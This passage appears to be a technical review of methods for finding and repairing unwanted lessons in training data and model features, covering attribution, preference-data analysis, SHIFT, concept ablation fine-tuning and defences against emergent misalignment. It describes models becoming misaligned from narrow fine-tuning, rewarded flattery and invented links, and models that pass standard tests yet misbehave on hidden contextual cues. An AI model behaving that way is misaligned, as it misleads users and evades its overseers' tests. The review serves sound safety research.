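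OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

This repair resembles the one for the newsgroup classifier in that people noticed a suspicious feature, judged which uses of it were legitimate and removed the rest from the data. But here the researchers only compared outputs and rewards and counted words, and did not need LIME, influence functions or any other formal explanation method. This worked because the fault consisted of a few unusual words that people had already noticed. The evidence for the cause is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI did not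 report training two otherwise identical models with and without the reward. It also gave no figures for a model trained on the filtered data.

### Ranking examples by their effect on a concept

No single word identifies the examples that teach a model to give harmful advice. Influence functions could rank the examples, but the top-ranked ones often share an answer's wording rather than its meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each example's effect on a concept inside the model, such as "evil". It represents the concept as a direction v in the model's activations, much as ClArC represents snow.

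In one test, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence traced it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also tested two much cheaper scores:

projection difference = v · (a_training − a_model)

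vector filter = v · a_training

Here a_training is the activations for the answer in the training example, and a_model is the activations for the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. If the training answer measures 5 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer measures 1, the projection difference is 4 and the vector filter gives 5. If the model's own answer also measures 5, the vector filter still gives 5, but the projection difference is 0, so the example would teach the model little.

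The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, which contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They then ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained the models.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the "evil" score that a judge model gave the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on all of them. With insecure code, the score rose about tenfold, from only about 1%. The vector filter did well when the training examples covered similar subjects to the test questions, but it sometimes missed the harmful examples among the mathematical mistakes.

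Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a real collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. This time the vector filter gave the best results overall.

| Fine-tuning data | "Evil" score (out of 100) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.5 | 38 |
| **All of OASST1** | 2.3 | 67 |
| **Safest 5% by vector filter** | 0.8 | 67 |

Training on the filtered data gave the same benefit as training on the full dataset, with less than a fifth of the increase in "evil". Some of this improvement may have come from using less data, since the models generally became less safe as they were trained on more. The vector filter was also about 20 times as fast, scoring 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. The time for Concept Influence doesn't include the computationally intensive step of calculating the inverse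 Hessian, which the vector filter doesn't need.

### Which bad examples matter most

Half of the examples in the four artificial datasets were harmless, so a filter could do well just by recognising bad advice. Paulo and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Concept Influence, tested whether attribution could do more. They used only harmful training examples, so a filter had to find differences among them. They compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

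For each selection, they removed 20% of the career advice and retrained OLMo 3 7B 12 times with different random choices.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| **None** | about 45% |
| **Random 20%** | about 45% |
| **Most influential 20%** | about 40% |
| **Least influential 20%** | almost 55% |
| **Most harmful 20% by WildGuard** | no significant change |
| **Least harmful 20% by WildGuard** | about 47% |

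The influence scores therefore contained information that WildGuard's ratings largely lacked, and they were informative in the middle of the ranking too. When the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential tenth.

WildGuard classified every example as harmful, so it could rank them only by small differences in its confidence. Even so, when the researchers trained models on 5% of the examples, WildGuard also identified which ones would cause more misalignment. In another experiment, where half the advice was good, WildGuard distinguished good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Filtering with WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering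 by influence. A developer who mainly needs to remove bad examples from good data may therefore not need attribution.

Neither method repairs the model if many bad examples remain. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the misalignment rate by only about five percentage points. Training on a random 5% of the dataset, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole dataset.

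The scores also depend on the model. For car advice, different models' scores mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice the correlation was sometimes negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still had some effect, but usually less than using OLMo's own. A developer who wants the full benefit would have to repeat the calculation for each model.

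Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain why some examples were more influential than others. They had a language model rate each example for properties such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by these ratings had less effect than selecting by influence. A developer can therefore use influence scores to choose which examples to delete, but the scores don't provide a rule for writing better ones.

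### Describing preference data before training

A preference dataset contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the one a rater chose. If raters tend to choose answers with emojis, a model can learn to use emojis whether or not they make an answer better. Describing how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones could reveal such cues before training.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between the two answers in a pair, then measured which ones predict the rater's choice. Across seven datasets, a few features that people could understand accounted for most of an opaque model's ability to predict those choices. The related *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that five to ten concepts, such as long answers with headings, accounted for much of the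 signal in six datasets.

The same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while the raters for two other datasets disliked them. Combining the datasets without noticing this would mix two different relations between answer and label, a form of concept shift. *What's In My Human Feedback?* also found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

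Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether such descriptions predict what a model will learn. They studied Dolci, a commonly used open preference dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B. They first grouped pairs of answers by subject, ignoring which answer the rater had chosen. Within each group, they measured how much more often a concept appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same measure for the rest of the dataset:

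Δ = (mean of u in the group) − (mean of u elsewhere)

In a simplified version with one feature per concept, u is 1 if only the chosen answer contains the concept, −1 if only the rejected answer does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the concept is refusal and the group contains dangerous requests. If only the chosen answer refuses in 10% of these pairs and only the rejected answer refuses in 40%, the mean of u is −0.3. If the mean elsewhere is 0.05, Δ is −0.35. Training on these pairs should make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

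The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed after training (R² = 0.9). A second method, which made predictions about particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%, partly because the prompts it singled out often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts used to check the predictions came from Dolci, so these figures do not measure how well the methods predict behaviour under shift.

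However, other tests confirmed some of the flaws. Dolci contained pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on separate safety benchmarks after training on it. The researchers also found pairs that rewarded flattery in answers to physics questions and made-up links to sources of help on sensitive subjects. Nobody had planted these flaws, so finding them is good evidence that explanations of a dataset can reveal unintended lessons before a model learns them.

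### Editing what the preferences teach

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to remove such lessons. One was to filter out whole examples or just the relevant words. Another, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model has less reason to adopt it when the instruction is absent. This resembles telling the model that insecure code is for teaching. They also tried reward shaping, which subtracts a score s for the unwanted concept from the reward r:

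r′ = r − λs

The number λ sets how strongly the concept counts against an answer. Another method changed the model's activations during training, and concept ablation fine-tuning also changes them, by removing chosen concepts.

In a controlled version of the goblin problem, the researchers added mentions of goblins to 5% of the fine-tuning examples and 5% of the preference pairs. The resulting model discussed goblins in half of its answers on one set of test prompts, and the edits greatly reduced how often it did so. Deleting individual words worked well for goblins but less well for broad traits like cheerfulness or overconfidence, which involve much more than a few words. OpenAI's word filter may therefore be a poor guide to repairing other habits.

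With the real Dolci data, deleting words and reward shaping worked best against excessive formatting. They reduced features such as bold text and tables to about their level before preference training, with little loss of accuracy. But an edit aimed at one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. For safety, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can remove examples that teach bad behaviour, but it can't strengthen good behaviour that the remaining data hardly teach.

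Narrow behaviours were harder to remove. The researchers tried to reduce four, including the flattery about physics and the invented links, but only the links showed a statistically reliable improvement. Filtering the preference data also failed to stop the model from writing questionable fan fiction. A search of the supervised fine-tuning data found a much larger group of similar examples. Repairing one stage of training may fail because an earlier stage taught the same behaviour.

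People can also correct plain-language descriptions of their preferences directly. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed participants what a model had inferred from their choices and let them edit it. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the edits improved predictions of participants' other choices. The earlier program EluciDebug similarly let users adjust the importance of words. The study shows that people can correct a model of their own preferences, but they would find it harder to judge which features of thousands of strangers' choices will cause harm in deployment.

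### Asking a model to read the data

A developer could have a strong language model read the training examples and look for problems, instead of calculating influence scores. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a review could predict the effects of fine-tuning. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase one kind of failure.

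Seventeen leading models did poorly when asked directly, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. A more structured system reached 0.80. It had GPT-5 search the dataset, read 100–200 of its 1,000 examples and write a report on any harmful patterns. A model then rated how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A logistic regression combined these ratings with how often the failure had followed earlier fine-tuning runs and how prone the model already was to it. Much of the improvement came from organising the reading and using past results, not just from using a more capable model.

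The researchers used the forecasts to help a classifier filter UltraChat, a real collection of conversations that had passed content moderation. On multiple-choice questions, this filtering led to the least additional misalignment in all four models tested, with a tie in one. Comparisons with randomly deleting the same number of examples gave mixed results.

Forecast-based filtering showed no clear benefit in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1. The measured increase in misalignment was 0.09 with this filtering, 0.12 with an ordinary classifier and 0.13 without filtering, and the uncertainty ranges for forecast-based filtering and no filtering overlapped. A repair that improves multiple-choice answers may therefore not improve the conversations users have.

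### The debate over pretraining

Pretraining data is harder to repair because the datasets are much larger and the same information can appear in many documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied how this repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They then measured how many of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

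TRAK found about 90% of them when each fact came from one document, but less than 10% when each came from 50. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, did well throughout, although the invented names made matching unusually easy.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging scores over whole documents when only a few words mattered. The usual loss made this worse. If a model already predicts a word with probability p, the gradients of the usual loss and of an alternative, the negative log-odds, are related by

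usual gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

For a word that the model predicts with 99% probability, the gradient of the usual loss is only 1% as large as that of the alternative loss. Once the model has learned a fact, the word that states it can therefore receive almost no credit. With the alternative loss, and counting only the highest-scoring words, the share of correct documents found rose by 35–72 percentage points, depending on the method.

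The change of loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. When the researchers removed the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 40% with the new loss and by 8% with the old one. This suggests that unreliable attribution can be partly fixed, although neither experiment involved pretraining a model from scratch.

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution should guide the choice of new data as well as rank the documents for one training run. They want researchers to find out what the useful or harmful documents have in common, test whether changing the data in that respect helps, and turn the result into a selection rule. Researchers could apply the rule without repeating the compute-heavy attribution calculation. They also warn against simply adding more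 of the documents that helped most in the past, because a model may have little left to learn from them.

Their main example is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on a small language model trained on a billion tokens (words or parts of words). Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Coalson and colleagues then trained the model with a penalty on only the 2% of tokens most associated with toxicity. This reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, while the model's fluency stayed within the normal range. Like Yu and colleagues' results, this suggests that whole documents are often the wrong unit for attribution.

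The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for larger ones, but this was tested only on the same collection of text. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show whether the rule would work on new text, or whether a toxicity classifier that needs little computation would have done as well. Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no new experiments. They accept that their position is wrong if rules derived from attribution do not beat simpler ways of selecting data when both use the same total amount of computation, including the computation needed to find the rules.

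### When attribution would be worth its cost

At the speed Kowal and colleagues measured, Concept Influence would take about two weeks to score a million examples, plus the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The vector filter would take about 16 hours. Tracing a bad behaviour to training examples also requires a model that has already learned the behaviour. A developer could spend the same money to have a language model read more of the data, or to test several filtered versions of it.

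The extra cost of attribution would be easiest to justify for data in which a careful reader can't tell which examples will do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues' experiment on data containing only bad advice provides some evidence that attribution can help there. But they compared it with a harmfulness classifier and ratings of a few chosen properties, not with a structured reader like the one in *Alignment Forecasting*.

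A direct test would give both methods the same total budget for computing and people's time. One team would trace a model's failures to its training examples, and the other would have a language model read the examples and propose changes. Some datasets should contain obviously bad examples, and others should contain examples that look harmless but cause failures in combination. Both teams would have to beat word matching, random deletion of the same amount of data, and a classifier that takes little compute. The researchers would retrain each model several times and judge it in open-ended conversations on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

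Attribution would be worth using if it produced safer models than reading did, without a greater loss of ability. It could also be worth using if it revealed a rule that worked on new datasets, even if reading took fewer resources for the first one. If the two methods worked equally well, reading would be preferable because a developer can do it before training starts. That would have been useful for GPT-5.5, although a model reading the examples one at a time might not have flagged occasional mentions of goblins.

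## Should the data be changed, or the features inside the model?

Deleting training examples can't remove a spurious cue that is in all of them. If the background matched the label in all 1,000 photographs of the 95/90 example, it would still match however the developer deleted or reweighted them. The developer would have to collect new photographs, edit the old ones, or stop the model from using the background.

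If the shape still indicated the right class 90% of the time, adding just 112 photographs with misleading backgrounds would make the shape more reliable than the background. But such photographs can be hard to get, for instance when each class comes from a different hospital. Some researchers therefore change the features inside the model instead of the data. Others doubt that anyone understands these features well enough to do this.

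### Switching off features in a biography classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for this situation. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Every professor in their training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

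SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each direction vᵢ represents one feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how active that feature is. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The method has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy. Switching off each feature separately would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. If a feature's activation is 3 and the loss falls by 0.2 per unit of activation, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.6. This step selected 67 features.
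2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. The researchers read passages of ordinary text that activated the feature strongly, and looked at which words became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biographies, so that it makes better use of the remaining features.

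The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in that column.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| **SHIFT** | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
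| **SHIFT, then retraining** | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| **Trained on balanced data** | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first row implies that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, these figures were about 95% and 91%. The repaired classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although two of the four groups were missing from its training set. Group DRO and last-layer retraining would have had no examples from those groups.

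Human judgement was useful, since worst-group accuracy was only 62.9% when Marks and colleagues instead used gender labels to choose 55 features to switch off. However, the people judging the features had set up the gender cue themselves. SHIFT only requires judging whether a feature is relevant, but the experiment doesn't show how well someone who did not expect a gender cue would do. The researchers also did not compare SHIFT with the most obvious change to the data, deleting names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies.

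### A faster search for the features

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for the first step. Its method, CircuitLasso, predicts the profession from the features at one layer using Lasso, the form of regression that LIME uses to select words. It ranks the features by the size of their weights, and a person picks out those related to gender. The method needs the model's activations but no gradients. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the biographies for three language models.

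| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| **SHIFT** | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| **CircuitLasso** | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| **SHIFT, then retraining** | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| **CircuitLasso, then retraining** | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| **Classifier using a few features** | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |

With retraining, CircuitLasso took 62 seconds on Pythia-70M and 125 on Gemma-2-9B, while SHIFT took 356 and 1,056. The two methods were about equally accurate. Retraining affected accuracy much more than the choice of method did, especially on Gemma-2-2B, where switching off features without retraining left worst-group accuracy at about 50% or lower. On the largest model, a simple classifier restricted to a few features did almost as well as either method.

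These times don't include the work of interpreting the features. CircuitLasso selected 59 features on Gemma-2-9B. Reading them at a minute each would take about an hour, whereas the faster search saved about 15 minutes.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss features related to a concept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so a newer model might do better.

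### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the cue, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) blocks unwanted concepts while a language model is learning. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAFT as a way to control what a model learns without changing its training data.

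They looked for candidate directions in the model's activations with sparse autoencoders or with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. They used only the training data and a fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary chat prompts. A person examined the text that activated each direction and chose the unwanted ones. During fine-tuning, CAFT removes each chosen direction v, scaled to length 1, from the activation h:

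h′ = h − (h·v)v

CAFT resembles ClArC's projection, except that it sets the value along the concept's direction to zero. It also removes the direction from the gradients, so training can't strengthen the concept through that direction.

The researchers applied CAFT to emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT made misaligned answers about ten times rarer, and the model still learned to write insecure code. PCA worked better than sparse autoencoders here, reducing misaligned answers 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B. Some of the removed directions were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.

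CAFT reduced misalignment by more than slower learning would explain. Models trained on fewer examples of insecure code were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. Interpreting directions to choose which ones to remove also worked better than removing random directions or the highest-ranked ones.

Two other tasks had a spurious cue in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but the training examples also followed gender stereotypes about professions. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sport and grammar, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. The researchers tested the models on examples where the cue pointed to the wrong answer. In some cases, CAFT raised accuracy from almost 0% to almost 100%. Sparse autoencoders worked better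 than PCA on these tasks.

CAFT failed when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate features for these related grammatical ideas. They also warn that training may get around the projection or produce a different unwanted behaviour. For emergent misalignment, they think adding examples of good behaviour is probably more effective. They recommend CAFT when such data are unavailable, for instance if a model behaves well in every test but differently in deployment, so that nobody knows what to correct. However, their experiments involved only faults that were easy to measure.

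In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared CAFT with several other methods in nine set-ups. In each, the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. On average, CAFT was worse than the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. One of those methods was the researchers' own, which trains the model with a small add-on that already has the unwanted trait, then removes the add-on. The confidence intervals were wide, and the ranking of the methods varied a lot between set-ups.

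### When training finds a way around the block

CAFT's developers were right to worry that a model might get around a blocked direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found this with a related method that penalises features instead of removing them. They identified 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B that could cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in a misaligned one. For features that increase with misalignment, the penalty is

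Σ max(0, z_new − z_original)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained or in the original. The penalty is zero unless training makes the feature more active than it was. (For features that decrease with misalignment, the sign is reversed.)

With a strong penalty, a single pass through the training data produced 93% less misalignment on average across six subjects, and performance on the training task fell only slightly. But over several more passes, the misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched again and found other features in the same layer that could also produce it. When they penalised those as well, misalignment stayed lower. On a smaller scale, Enouen and Galhotra's bird classifier also replaced one concept with another, using "water" after they removed "beach".

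This problem is most serious when the training data keep rewarding the unwanted behaviour. Changing the data can remove that reward, but blocking a feature removes only one way of getting it.

### How reliable are the features?

Even a perfect projection is useless if the features are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activations fairly well without finding the concepts behind them.

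SHIFT works less well when the autoencoders are missing features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, repeated the biographies experiment with autoencoders cut down to an eighth of their original features. Worst-group accuracy was 48.6% after SHIFT and 57.1% after retraining, compared with 76.0% and 89.0% for the full autoencoders. Training the small autoencoders further on text similar to five of the biographies raised the figures to 78.8% and 88.5%. Specialised autoencoders can therefore fill some gaps, but someone must know which subject to specialise in. The researchers used gender labels to choose the features, so these results don't show whether a person could have recognised those features.

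A feature's description can also be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified text about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone using SHIFT to remove information about nationality might have kept this feature because of its description.

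The same study tested whether classifiers built on these features handle covariate shift better. It used eight tasks with shifted test data, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On average, the feature-based classifiers did worse than logistic regression on the language model's raw activations.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, and it did not respond to the French translation of the phrase. The feature represented the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. Removing features that a language model considered spurious helped only slightly, raising AUC by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the main problem was features failing to generalise, rather than spurious features.

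Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Simple linear classifiers on the raw activations did better than classifiers using sparse autoencoders. Partly for this reason, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Defenders of SHIFT can reply that it subtracts only a few features and leaves the rest of the activation intact, while a classifier built only on sparse features loses everything the autoencoder missed. But dataset shift can still make SHIFT less effective. If a gender feature responded only to English, switching it off would not remove gender from a French biography.

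Better training may also make the features more robust. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the words or word parts in the training text with "..." so that autoencoders would rely less on words that often occur together. Average AUC on the eight shifted tasks rose by 1.48% for one language model and 2.4% for another, but classifiers on the raw activations still did better. CAFT does not depend on sparse autoencoders, since its best results on emergent misalignment came from using PCA instead.

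### Adding good examples

The alternative for language models is to add examples of good behaviour to the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this with an intervention inside the model other than CAFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice.

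To choose useful examples, they compared how well an aligned model and several misaligned models predicted each answer in a general collection of conversations. Each example received the score

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L is the loss and ε is a small number that prevents extreme scores. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer unlikely, so training on it should counteract misalignment. The researchers left out refusals, because adding many of them made the model's other answers less coherent.

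Inside the model, the researchers used preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the model doesn't need to learn it, then removes it afterwards. The table averages results across the four datasets. The last column shows how often the model gave the bad answers it was trained to give, which the researchers counted as successful learning.

| | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Learned the narrow task |
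|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| **Preventive steering** | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| **5% selected examples** | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the misalignment. Steering kept the answers more coherent, while the added examples interfered less with the training task. The difference in interference was larger in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where normal training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With steering, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the steering strength. With randomly chosen good examples, it reached 91–94%. This is good evidence for trying extra data first when suitable examples exist, although most of the results come from single training runs.

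However, adding data can leave a hidden fault. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples could pass standard tests with no misaligned answers, yet misbehave when a prompt contained certain contextual cues. Training on good data afterwards had the same limitation. Both methods reduced the misbehaviour, but a developer relying on standard tests would think the repair was complete. The study did not test CAFT, so it does not show whether blocking a concept avoids this problem.

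### When each approach makes sense

Changing the data is usually the better choice when someone can see the failure and supply correct examples. Other people can inspect the new data and use them to train other models, whereas directions inside one model are generally useless in another. Many developers fine-tune closed models through an online service and cannot access the models' activations.

Changes to features can be recorded too. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained models to predict from discharge notes whether patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They subtracted features that represented templates, separators and other artifacts, and kept a list of what they had suppressed and which clinical concepts supported each prediction. A hospital could review that list more easily than thousands of edited notes. The models were more accurate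 than the same models with standard fine-tuning, but the main test used notes from the same collection as the training notes, so it does not show how they would perform at another hospital.

Intervening in the model makes the most sense when every example contains the cue, counterexamples are unavailable, and the model represents the cue separately from the real sign. Gender in the biographies met all three conditions, but the two kinds of grammar question did not meet the last. A short training run also helps because it gives the model less time to learn a way around the intervention.

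The two approaches can work together. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's but responded mainly to punctuation. It led them to discover that ChatGPT's texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and people's with a space. A developer could remove this cue by deleting the last character of every text, without changing the model's features. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2016. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression could also reveal the cue.

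### A comparison at equal cost

Existing comparisons don't settle which approach makes better use of a developer's resources. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that it compares how effective defences are, not the resources they require. One of those defences added no training examples, while another increased their number by 50%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that CAFT needs a new sparse autoencoder and human interpretation for every model, and recommends stopping training early instead. CAFT also works with PCA, so it doesn't always need a sparse autoencoder, but the interpretation does take time. Early stopping is a poor remedy for many spurious cues, since networks often learn the cue before the real sign.

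A fair test would give each team the same total budget for people's time, computing and new data. One team would collect or edit examples, another would find and block features, and a third could use features to decide which data to change. The budget should cover any autoencoders the teams have to train. The test should also include simple alternatives, such as deleting the suspected cue from the inputs, as Mu and Chen did in one of their comparisons.

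The researchers should vary how long it takes to find a counterexample and how many models need the repair. In the photograph example, suppose that finding a new picture and judging a feature each take one minute. Collecting 112 pictures would take almost two hours, while judging 67 features, as in the biographies experiment, would take just over one. Judging features would be faster for a single model. For two models it would take 134 minutes, so collecting one set of pictures for both would be the better choice if the two repairs worked equally well.

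Some cues should be easy to name and others hard to separate from the real sign. The teams should train long enough to see whether a blocked behaviour returns, and test the models on data from a new source, including prompts that resemble the original training examples. Blocking features would be worthwhile if it gave better results than adding new data when counterexamples were expensive, and if those results lasted through longer training.
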